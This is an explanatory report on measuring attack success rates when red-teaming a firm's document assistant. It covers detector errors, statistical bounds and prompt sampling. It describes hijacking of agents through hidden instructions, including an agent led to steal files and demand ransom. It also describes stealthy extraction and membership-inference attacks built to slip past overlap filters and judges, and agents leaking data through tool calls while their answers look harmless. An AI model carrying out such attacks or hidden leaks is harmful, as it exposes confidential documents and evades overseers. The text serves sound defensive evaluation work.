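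The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found it useful to break down results by task when it tested an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent had to read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% over five malicious tasks, but the rates for individual tasks ranged from far below to far above that average. Attacks succeeded much less often at getting the agent to send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom than at getting it to send a harmless e-mail to a stranger. CAISI points out that the low rate for the ransom task doesn't make it a minor risk.

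The rates in a breakdown can't be meaningfully compared across families. Garak's *FAQ* gives this warning about scores from different probes. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that one set of prompts may be harder than another, as a graduate exam is harder than a beginner's test. So the firm can't conclude from rates of 5% for document requests and 0.11% for everything else that its assistant is 45 times as vulnerable to document requests, because those prompts may be better attacks.

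Some probe families are harder than others, so garak compares a model's pass rate in each family with the average and spread among recent models. This can show that a model is worse than its peers, but a model that matches its peers may still leak often. If the firm writes a family for its own documents, there are no reference results for it unless someone runs it on other systems.

To get a rate for a particular threat, the firm can reweight its results by replacing the suite's weights *wᵢ* with the shares in its definition of the target rate. Suppose the 40 document prompts targeted three types of file. The last two columns show the goals of two possible attackers, each using an ordinary employee account.

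| Files sought | Prompts | Flagged responses | ASR | Curious employee | Rival with a stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | 10 | 9 of 50 | 18% | 80% | 10% |
| Contracts | 10 | 1 of 50 | 2% | 15% | 40% |
| Technical reports | 20 | 0 of 100 | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Weighted rate | 40 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 14.7% | 2.6% |

The same responses give an estimated rate of 14.7% for the employee and 2.6% for the rival. Readers can't calculate either figure from the 0.6% alone, so a tester who wants others to be able to reweight the results has to publish the counts for each probe family.

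The shares are the least reliable part of this calculation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that comparisons between kinds of risk make sense if the prompts follow the distribution of harmful requests in real use. A firm could start from its assistant's logs, but these contain only what people have tried so far, and few firms will have enough recorded attacks to estimate the shares precisely. It is safer to calculate the overall rate for several plausible attackers, each with different shares, than to rely on one set.

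Reweighting also can't supply missing tests. If no prompt asks for a translation of a confidential file, the firm has no rate to weight for such requests. Reweighting doesn't correct for weak prompts within a family either, and these can greatly lower the measured rate. Against one assistant in LeakDojo, the success rate ranged from 4% to 99% depending on the attack. A large weight also magnifies the effect of chance in a small family. Almost all of the 14.7% comes from ten prompts about personnel files.

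A firm that can't agree on weights can instead report the rate for the worst family, here 18% for personnel files. Adding harmless prompts to other families doesn't lower this figure. However, ranking models by their worst family can give a different order from ranking them by an equally weighted average. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's worst category was the tree of attacks, at 81.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's was malware, at 89.5%. R1 therefore looks safer than V3 on the worst category and on the published average, but less safe when all categories count equally.

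The worst family may also rank highest only because its sample is small. If a family consists of one prompt sent five times, a single flag gives it a rate of 20%, enough to put it above the personnel files. Or it may concern insults, which are irrelevant to confidentiality. The firm would do better to use the worst result among the families that seek documents, and to require a minimum number of prompts in each.

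### The case for a single total

A single number is useful to managers, who can track it from month to month, compare products and set a limit for release. garak's maintainers accept this need and offer a total score from 1.0 to 5.0, described in *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*. For each combination of plug-in and detector, garak takes the lower of two grades on its usual scale, one for the pass rate and one for how the model compares with others. It then computes a harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly, for the most important tier of plug-ins and another for the second tier. The final score weights the first tier twice as heavily as the second and leaves out lower tiers.

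This is harder to dilute than a plain percentage, but enough high grades can still offset a low one. If a tier has four results with grade 5 and one with grade 1, the harmonic mean is 2.8, compared with an ordinary average of 4.2. If it has nineteen results with grade 5 and one with grade 1, the harmonic mean rises to 4.2. The maintainers tell users to compare scores only between runs with the same version and configuration of garak, and they call it a security risk to rely on the score instead of the full results.

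A plain ASR works worse as a release limit. If the engineering firm allowed at most 1%, an assistant could pass with 20 flags in 2,000 responses, and all 20 might be leaked documents. The rate for document prompts would then be 10%, twice the present rate. If the limit were 0.5%, the current assistant would fail, but the tester could make it pass by adding 400 more general prompts. At the current rate for general prompts, these would add 2,000 responses and about two flags, lowering the overall ASR to 0.35%.

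A total works better for tracking changes between versions, provided the suite and settings stay fixed. A sudden rise is a good reason to check the breakdown. A steady total is less informative, because changes can cancel out. If the next version produced twelve leaks and no other failures, the managers would again see 0.6%, even though the rate for document prompts had risen from 5% to 6%. A limit on the number of flags in each probe family that seeks documents would be as easy to apply as a limit on the total, and nobody could meet it by adding requests for malware.

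## Which leaks can the detector recognise, and how do its errors change the rate?

The engineering firm's rates have so far counted every flag as a leak and every other response as a failed attack. But a detector can flag a harmless response, or miss one that reveals the letter about a colleague's illness. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the detector as a stand-in, often a poor one, for the success criterion in the target rate's definition. How good a stand-in it is depends on what it compares the response with.

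### What each kind of detector looks for

The simplest detector searches the response for an exact string, such as a payroll number from the letter or a canary (an invented secret that the tester has planted in a document). If the string is long and occurs nowhere else, a match is almost certainly a real disclosure. Finding no match is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the model may put a space in the number or mention the illness without the number. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) read 200 outputs from assistants they had attacked and judged that 100 gave away sensitive content. Exact matching had flagged 88 of these and missed the other 12. Their attack prompts asked fairly directly for the stored content, so reworded leaks may be more common when people ask ordinary questions.

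A badly chosen string also makes the detector flag replies that leak nothing. In *Agentic Security*, a 2026 paper on automated penetration testing, a scanner reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. The firm would have the same problem if its detector searched for the colleague's name, since a polite refusal is likely to repeat it.

Text-overlap detectors compare the response with the stored chunks and flag it if enough of the wording matches. LeakDojo uses this method with a threshold of half a chunk. A tester can catch a single damaging sentence from a long letter by looking for shorter shared runs of words, but this also produces more false flags from standard contract clauses. Translated or encoded text shares hardly any words with the original, so the detector can miss it. The detector can decode a response before comparing it, but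 only from encodings that the tester thought of.

Classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories, such as hate speech or personal data. A classifier doesn't need a copy of the document, so it might recognise a diagnosis even in a paraphrase. However, it can't identify where the diagnosis came from, and the price in a confidential contract may not fit any of its categories.

A language-model judge reads the response together with written instructions and can compare meanings. If the tester also gives it the letter, the judge can recognise that "off until March for treatment" comes from that letter. Without the letter, the judge has to guess whether the statement is confidential, public or made up.

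The table gives the result one would normally expect for five responses about the letter. The exact string is the payroll number.

| Response | Exact string | Text overlap | Personal-data classifier | Judge with the letter and the user's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy, to an ordinary employee | Finds | Finds | Finds | Finds |
| "Off until March for treatment", to an ordinary employee | Misses | Misses | May find | Usually finds |
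| French translation, to an ordinary employee | May find | Misses | May find | Usually finds |
| Encoded copy, to an ordinary employee | Misses | Misses | Misses | May find |
| Full copy, to a personnel officer | False flag | False flag | False flag | Usually passes |

The first and last responses have identical text, so only a detector with access to the user's permissions can label both correctly. If the firm logs the account and the fetched chunks, a program can find every response where a forbidden chunk reached the model. A judge or a person still has to check whether the response discloses any of that chunk.

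### Leaks that look like normal use

The IKEA attack asks ordinary questions about the knowledge base's subject and uses the answers to choose further topics. Its normal form does not include the instruction to copy that LeakDojo added. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran this form for 256 questions against knowledge bases of medical dialogues, legal contracts, general reference texts, and material on Harry Potter and Pokémon. They measured extraction efficiency, which corresponds to cumulative leakage in LeakDojo.

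On an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B without defences, IKEA's efficiency was between 58% and 87%, depending on the documents. Wang and colleagues then added a filter that blocked responses whose text overlap with the documents exceeded 0.5. On the medical dialogues, the filter cut the efficiency of DGEA, which asks for the documents outright, from 41% to 4%, but cut IKEA's only from 87% to 85%. Across the five knowledge bases, the share of IKEA's questions that got an answer dropped by at most five percentage points.

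A scanner that detected leaks with the same rule would therefore flag few of IKEA's responses, and its ASR would be close to zero. With the filter on, the average overlap between IKEA's extracts and the original documents was only 0.11 to 0.29. Wang and colleagues report "attack success rates" of 69% to 94% without defences, but these count questions that the assistant answered, whether or not the answer disclosed anything.

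A test of a copied knowledge base gives better evidence that the answers carried information from the documents. Wang and colleagues gave a second assistant the material about Pokémon that IKEA had extracted in 512 questions with the filter on. The assistant answered 41% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 3% with material from RAG-Thief and none with material from DGEA.

Wang and colleagues mainly worry about a customer who copies a valuable knowledge base by asking questions the assistant is supposed to answer. At the engineering firm, the same questions would leak only material that the employee's account is not permitted to open.

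The Interrogation Attack is a form of membership inference aimed at one particular document. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that the attacker already has the document's text. A language model writes 30 natural yes-or-no questions about it, and the attacker compares the assistant's answers with the right ones. The document's score is

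score = (correct answers − *λ* × "don't know" answers) / 30

where *λ* sets the penalty for not knowing. An assistant that has the document should score higher than one that has to rely on the model's general knowledge.

Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical texts with four models, using 1,000 documents that were in the knowledge base and 1,000 that weren't. The attack gave a random document from the knowledge base a higher score than a random absent one 92.7% to 99.5% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly identified 1% of the absent documents as present, it found 26% to 91% of those that were present. A classifier based on GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of the attack's questions as suspicious, and a commercial filter from Lakera flagged 5%.

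The responses consist of "yes", "no" or "I don't know", so a text-overlap detector has nothing to match. Even a good judge would probably mark each response as safe, because one answer reveals very little and the attacker learns the secret from the pattern across thirty answers. A scanner that labels responses one at a time could therefore report an attack success rate of zero for an attack that succeeded. To detect the attack, the tester would have to score the whole series of questions as one attempt.

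The attack doesn't work equally well on all documents. *BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) found that on medical dialogues, the accuracy of yes-or-no answers overlapped heavily between documents the assistant held and documents it didn't. In one set-up with a Llama model, none of the earlier methods tested classified more than 76.1% of documents correctly. The paper's own method, which measures how answers improve when the assistant is allowed to write more, classified 98.2% correctly. So the earlier methods' weak results didn't show that attackers were unable to tell which documents the assistant held.

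Only someone who already has a document's text can use the Interrogation Attack. An employee who suspects that the firm plans redundancies in Leeds can't run it, but a journalist with a copy of the plan could use it to check whether the firm has the same document.

### Data that leaves outside the answer

Some assistants are agents, meaning the model can call tools, for instance to open a web page or send an e-mail. The information it passes to a tool may reach an outsider without appearing in the answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that sensitive data left the system in 423 of 480 attacks on an agent, and that the final answer looked harmless in 95% of those cases. The study used a small model in conditions that favoured the attacker, so the proportion may be much lower in commercial products. But a detector that reads only the final answer would have missed nearly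 all of these leaks.

Huang and colleagues measured leakage through the arguments of tool calls, which are the text that a model passes to a tool. Depending on the model, 27% to 100% of their attack queries led to a leak this way. When they removed the explicit cues to disclose data, the rate fell below 3% for every model.

When several agents share a task, information can also leak through the messages between them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a leakage rate of 68.8% for these messages and 27.2% for final outputs. An audit of the final outputs alone will miss leaks in the messages, though whether those leaks do harm depends on who can read them. The engineering firm can ignore tool calls if its assistant can only write text to the user, but if the assistant can send e-mail, the scanner has to record what it sends.

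### From the observed rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Its sensitivity, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of real leaks that it flags. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other responses that it flags by mistake. Suppose a proportion *p* of *N* responses are real leaks. The detector should flag about TPR × *Np* of the leaks and FPR × *N*(1 − *p*) of the rest. Dividing the sum by *N* gives

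expected ASR = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

If nothing leaks, *p* is zero and the expected ASR equals the false-positive rate (FPR). With an FPR of 0.5%, the 2,000 responses in the invented run would yield about ten flags even if none contained a leak. The run had twelve flags, so false positives alone could nearly explain the 0.6% that the managers saw.

The breakdown by family makes this unlikely. An FPR of 0.5% would produce about one false flag among the 200 responses to document prompts and nine among the 1,800 responses to general prompts. The run had ten flags in the first group and two in the second. If the responses were independent, the chance of two or fewer flags with nine expected would be below 1 in 100, so the detector's FPR for general prompts is probably lower than 0.5%.

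To estimate the true rate from the observed one, rewrite the equation as ASR = FPR + *p*(TPR − FPR) and solve for *p*:

*p* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.5% on the document prompts, the observed rate of 5% implies a true rate of (0.05 − 0.005) / (0.60 − 0.005), or about 7.6%, which is about 15 leaks in 200 responses. The detector would have found nine of these, missed six and added one false flag. The table shows how the estimate changes with other assumptions.

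| Sensitivity | FPR 0% | FPR 0.5% | FPR 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 7.4% |

The same ten flags are compatible with true rates from 2.3% to 16.7%. The estimate also becomes unstable when the detector's sensitivity is low. One more flag among the 200 responses raises it by 0.8 percentage points at a sensitivity of 60%, but by more than five points at a sensitivity of 10%.

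Correcting each prompt family separately is safer. Applied to the whole run with the same error rates, the formula gives a true rate of 0.17%, or about three leaks, which contradicts the 15 estimated for the document prompts alone. This happens because the general prompts had fewer flags than an FPR of 0.5% predicts, so the formula in effect gives them minus twelve leaks. A negative estimate is a sign that the error rates don't fit or that chance had a large effect.

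Sensitivity also depends on the mix of leaks. Suppose the detector finds 95% of copies, 30% of paraphrases and no bare confirmations that a document exists. If the firm's leaks are 50% copies, 40% paraphrases and 10% confirmations, the detector's overall sensitivity is about 60%. If the firm then adds a summariser and the shares become 10%, 80% and 10%, sensitivity drops to about 34%. With the same 15 leaks, the expected ASR falls from 5% to 3%, so the summariser appears to have prevented some leaks when it only reworded them.

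False flags matter most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* puts the sensitivity of typical pattern-matching scorers at roughly 90% and their false positive rate at roughly 30%. If 1% of attacks really succeed, such a scorer would flag about 31% of responses by the paper's formula, and only about 3% of those flags would be correct.

### Measured error rates

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* checked the late-2024 versions of garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against more than 1,000 hand-assigned labels. garak had the largest margin of error, up to 26%, which the paper equates with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT, which uses language-model judges, was the most reliable overall, but its margin of error was still 22.7% for multi-turn conversations with Llama 3.

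Some of the mistakes were simple. One rule classified a response as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the response was an offer to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because it required a colon after a name. garak has changed a good deal since 2024, so the figures shouldn't be used for a current version. They also concern jailbreaks and code, where the detector's task differs from recognising a firm's documents.

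*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight detectors on the same outputs from two Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 responses by hand, including those that no detector had flagged, and counted 48 (4.6%) as successful attacks. The table shows four of the detectors, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Detector | Successes missed | False flags | Sensitivity | FPR | ASR |
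|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation gives the attack success rate closest to the hand-labelled 4.6%, but it missed nearly three quarters of the successful attacks, and 45 of its 58 flags were wrong. Its rate is close because the missed attacks and wrong flags happened to cancel out. An attack success rate near the true value is therefore poor evidence that a detector works.

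The HarmBench classifier's average error rates resemble those assumed for the engineering firm, but its sensitivity was 77% on Llama-2 and only 38% on Llama-3, where it missed many fake news stories and reviews. Correcting Llama-3's observed rate of 1.9% with the average error rates would give about 2.4%, less than half the hand-labelled rate of 5.0%. Published error rates can be just as misleading when applied to another assistant or kind of probe. In *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, a judge's F1 score (which combines misses and false flags) ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the type of attack.

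The threshold for counting an attack as successful also changes the rate. One judge in the study by Wan and colleagues rated harm from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5 did. The study gives good reason to measure a detector's sensitivity to document leaks, but it can't provide that figure because its labels came from a single person and concern harmful content.

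### Reading the responses that the detector passed

Testers often check a detector by reading what it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this with 6,642 human labels. People labelled only responses that one automatic judge had flagged, because reading the far more numerous unflagged ones would have cost too much. The paper corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flags that are real successes.

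Reading the flagged responses removes false flags, but it can only lower the rate. If the engineering firm reads its ten flagged document responses and finds that nine are leaks, the corrected rate is 4.5%. The reviewers never see the six leaks that the detector missed, and they would get the same 4.5% if it had missed sixty.

To find misses, someone has to read responses that the detector passed. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, describes an audit in which reviewers judged 100 recorded runs, drawn at random regardless of outcome, without seeing the automatic labels. The automatic judge had wrongly flagged four runs as successful attacks and missed no successful attack in the sample.

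The firm could have reviewers check a random sample of 95 of the 190 unflagged document responses. If they find three leaks, the best estimate for all 190 is six. Adding the nine confirmed leaks gives 15 in 200, or 7.5%. The firm could then also estimate the detector's sensitivity as 9/15, or 60%, instead of assuming it. A much smaller sample would be unreliable. If six of the 190 are leaks, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about half the time.

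Only about one in ten unflagged responses answers a document prompt, so reviewers would waste most of their effort on a sample drawn from the whole run. They also need the fetched chunks and the account's permissions, or they will make the same mistakes as a detector that reads only the text. Because each prompt has five responses, the missed leaks may all come from one or two prompts that reliably produce a paraphrase. With only 190 responses, the firm could reasonably read them all instead of sampling.

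## How high could the true rate be when few or no probes succeed?

Even with a perfect detector, the engineering firm would probably have measured a different rate if its tester had written other prompts. The 20 prompts about technical reports produced no leak in 100 responses, but such reports could still leak. How high the true rate could be depends mainly on how many independent attempts the tester made. In the simplest case, the tester draws prompts at random from a large population of possible attacks and sends each one once.

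### No successes

Suppose a share *p* of the prompts in that population would make the assistant leak. A random prompt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, a test of 40 prompts comes out clean 13% of the time, so a clean test is weak evidence against a rate of 5%. If *p* is 10%, it comes out clean only 1.5% of the time. By convention, the upper bound is the rate at which a clean test has a 5% chance:

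(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and that of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, asked surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read about an operation with no reported complications.

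| Independent prompts, none successful | Upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |

If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such tests would produce no leaks. By the same formula, a tester needs 299 prompts without a leak to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how well a test with no successful attacks can distinguish between two possible success rates. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If all of them fail, that result is about 14 times as likely under a true rate of 0.5% as under 1%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely under 0.05% as under 0.1%, so a test of this size is nearly useless for showing that a rate of 0.1% has been halved.

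The bound applies only to flagged leaks. If the detector finds only 60% of leaks, as in the earlier example, the bound on the true leak rate is the bound on the flagged rate divided by 0.6. For 200 prompts with no flagged leaks, it rises from 1.5% to 2.5%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to such bounds because people then use them in other calculations. If the firm multiplied 7.2% by the number of attacks it expects, it would be treating the worst plausible rate as its best estimate. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from a prior, a probability distribution for the rate based on what is already known, and update it with the test result.

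Testers who claim to know nothing beforehand still have to choose a prior, and the choice affects the answer. After 40 failures, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 2.4%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.2%. A firm that has tested several similar assistants may have good information to base a prior on, but a firm testing its first one probably doesn't and would do better to report the count and the bound.

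### Small counts

When some probes succeed, the true rate could be higher or lower than the observed rate. The lower limit of the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval is the rate at which the tester would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many successes as were observed. The upper limit is the rate at which the tester would have a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer.

Many reports use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. It is the observed rate *r* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). The table compares the two methods. The last two rows treat the run's responses as independent, although they weren't.

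| Successes | Rate | Normal approximation | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 3 of 40 | 7.5% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 1.6% to 20.4% |
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.0% to 8.0% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 12 of 2,000 | 0.6% | 0.26% to 0.94% | 0.31% to 1.05% |

When none of 40 probes succeeds, the normal approximation gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that leaks are impossible. With three successes, its interval includes negative rates. The exact upper limit for 0 of 40 is 8.8% here because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end. A one-sided limit, which allows the full 5% there, would be 7.2%.

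Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger in smaller tests.

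Averaging the normal interval's coverage over all possible rates makes the interval look more reliable than it is for rare leaks. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 independent prompts finds no leak 37% of the time. The interval then shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage at that rate can't exceed 63%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate rate. The exact interval is safe but usually somewhat wider than necessary. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks and found that none of 240 attack scenarios led to an unsafe action when a policy gate checked the agent's actions. It reports a Wilson interval with an upper limit of 1.58%. This limit is more useful than the observed 0%, but it would be too low if many of the scenarios were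 variations on the same attack.

### Five responses to one prompt

For the firm's document prompts, the ASR was 10 of 200 responses, with an exact interval of 2.4% to 9.0%. Hit@5, the share of prompts with at least one leak, was 3 of 40, with an exact interval of 1.6% to 20.4%. The two intervals don't conflict, because they estimate different quantities.

The first interval is too narrow because it treats the 200 responses as independent, although they came from running 40 prompts five times each. If each response had an independent 5% chance of leaking, about nine of the 40 prompts would have leaked at least once. Only three did, and one of them leaked all five times. A repeated prompt normally fetches the same chunks, so a prompt that leaks once is likely to leak again.

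To correct for this, let prompt *i* leak with probability *pᵢ* each time the tester sends it. Call the variance of *pᵢ* between prompts *B*, and the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is the variance between responses to the same prompt, *W*. If the tester sends *n* prompts *m* times each, then

variance of the measured rate = (*B* + *W*/*m*) / *n*

Independent responses would give a variance of (*B* + *W*) / (*nm*). The ratio of the two is the design effect:

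design effect = (*mB* + *W*) / (*B* + *W*) = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. The design effect ranges from 1 when *ρ* = 0, where every response counts in full, to *m* when *ρ* = 1, where five responses to a prompt provide no more information than one.

In the invented run, three of the 40 document prompts had leak rates of 100%, 80% and 20%, and the other 37 had rates of zero. The variance of these observed rates, which already includes the *W*/*m* part, is 0.0405. Dividing it by 40 gives 0.00101, the variance of the overall leak rate. If the 200 responses were independent, that variance would be 0.05 × 0.95 / 200, or 0.00024. The design effect is therefore about 4.3, and the 200 responses carry roughly as much information as 47 independent ones. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points instead of 1.5.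 A Wilson interval for a rate of 5% in a sample of 47 runs from about 1.5% to 15.3%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of correction from the social sciences to language model evaluation. He compared standard errors with and without the correction on benchmarks whose questions come in groups, using models from Anthropic, his employer. The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. It hardly changed the standard error on RACE-H, another reading test.

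The correction is less reliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that Miller's intervals were also too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all the sizes they tried. The firm's estimate of 4.3 is uncertain too, because it depends almost entirely on three prompts.

No probes for technical reports succeeded, but the upper bound on their true rate also depends on what counts as independent. It would be 3.0% with 100 independent responses, but is 13.9% with 20 independent prompts. If the true rate were 13.9%, the reweighted estimate for a rival with a stolen account would rise from 2.6% to about 9.5%.

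### Prompts with a common source

Some prompts may also differ only slightly. Suppose the tester made the 40 document prompts from ten templates, each filled in with four colleagues' names. If all three successful prompts came from one template, only one of the ten templates worked. The exact interval for the share of templates that work runs from 0.3% to 44.5%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much such common sources matter. In one experiment, a small language model answered school mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each problem template by changing names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and compared the model's scores on them. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when each set had one version of each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten versions of each of ten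 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both designs, but in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Qiu also tested whether a pilot study could predict how much precision is lost by concentrating the test on ten templates. Qiu used results from 15 of the original questions to predict the factor by which the standard deviation would grow, then measured that factor on other questions. Over 20 ways of splitting the questions, the median prediction was 3.49 and the median measurement was 3.52. Single predictions were off by up to 16%.

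A common source sometimes matters much less. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming tasks from 12 software projects. The correlation within a project was only about 0.03, compared with about 0.74 within a GSM-Symbolic template. Taking 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. So the firm can't use a design effect from another test. It should record which template and target document each prompt came from and calculate its own.

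### New prompts or more repeats

Suppose the firm can afford 200 responses. If *T* = *nm* is the total number of responses, the variance formula becomes

variance = (*mB* + *W*) / *T*

The term *mB* grows with every repeat, so the variance is lowest when the tester sends as many different prompts as possible, once each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for comparisons between models. For the invented run, the estimates are *B* ≈ 0.0385 and *W* ≈ 0.010.

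| Different prompts | Responses to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 2 | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 5 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 10 | 4.4 points |

If the firm keeps its 40 prompts, repeating them adds little precision. The standard error is 3.2 points when each prompt is sent five times. It would be 3.5 points if each were sent once, and 3.1 if each were sent an unlimited number of times.

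Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much the same in real data. They had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each under two prompts, and an online judge checked every program. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result all five times. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by at most 14% for the typical model and at most 23% for any model. They used a fairly low temperature, so repeats may be more useful for an assistant whose answers vary more.

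*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to use a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as first adding more questions and then rewording them.

These comparisons count only the cost of responses, but someone also has to write each new prompt. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of repeats when both cost money:

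*m* = √((*W*/*B*) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of a response))

With the firm's estimates, one response per prompt is best if a new prompt costs about four times as much as a response. The firm's five repeats would be about right if a prompt cost nearly 100 times as much as a response, which is plausible when a specialist writes prompts by hand and a program checks the responses. Repeats are also the obvious use for leftover money when there are no new prompts left to test, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) points out for test scenarios in general. A tester also needs at least two responses to some prompts to estimate *B* and *W*.

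The advice reverses if the firm only wants to know how these 40 prompts perform on the current assistant. Differences between prompts then add no sampling error, so the variance is *W*/(*nm*). The standard error is 0.7 points, less than half the figure calculated by treating the 200 responses as independent. That calculation therefore understates the uncertainty for new prompts and overstates it for these 40. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their programming results, where intervals from pooled runs were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same problems.

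Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. The prompt that leaked in one of five responses might never leak at temperature zero, and the firm would then miss a leak that employees could trigger under normal settings.

### How the tester selects prompts

The formulas assume that the tester draws prompts at random. In practice, testers and scanners select prompts in several ways, some of which change the rate as well as its precision.

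A random subset of a large pool gives an unbiased estimate for that pool, and the estimate becomes more precise as the subset covers more of the pool, because fewer prompts remain untested. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the exact correction, which multiplies the part of the variance due to differences between prompts by 1 − *n*/*N* for *n* prompts out of *N*. If the firm's 40 prompts were a random draw from a pool of 100, the standard error for the pool would be about 2.5 points instead of 3.2. But a random subset can miss a small group of prompts. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are meant to obtain documents, a random draw of 100 leaves out all ten about 35% of the time.

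The tester can avoid this with a stratified sample, drawing a separate random sample from each group and then reweighting the results. The firm can put most of its prompts in the groups with the greatest weight and uncertainty. Its estimate of 14.7% for a curious employee depends heavily on two successful prompts out of ten about personnel files, and the standard error is nearly ten percentage points. If 32 of the 40 prompts had concerned personnel files, with similar variation between prompts, the standard error would have been about 5.4 points.

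A fixed cap per family, such as garak's 256 prompts, gives large families less weight in the total than their share of the prompts. Suppose one family has 5,000 possible prompts, 2% of which work, and another has 200, 20% of which work. The rate over all 5,200 prompts is 2.7%. With a cap of 256, the scanner sends 256 prompts from the first family and all 200 from the second, and the expected rate is 9.9%. Qiu found a smaller bias of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, where drawing projects with equal probability, whatever their size, lowered the average score by three to four points. The tester can correct for this by reweighting the families, but only if the capped prompts are drawn at random from each family, because the first 256 entries in a sorted list might all use the same template.

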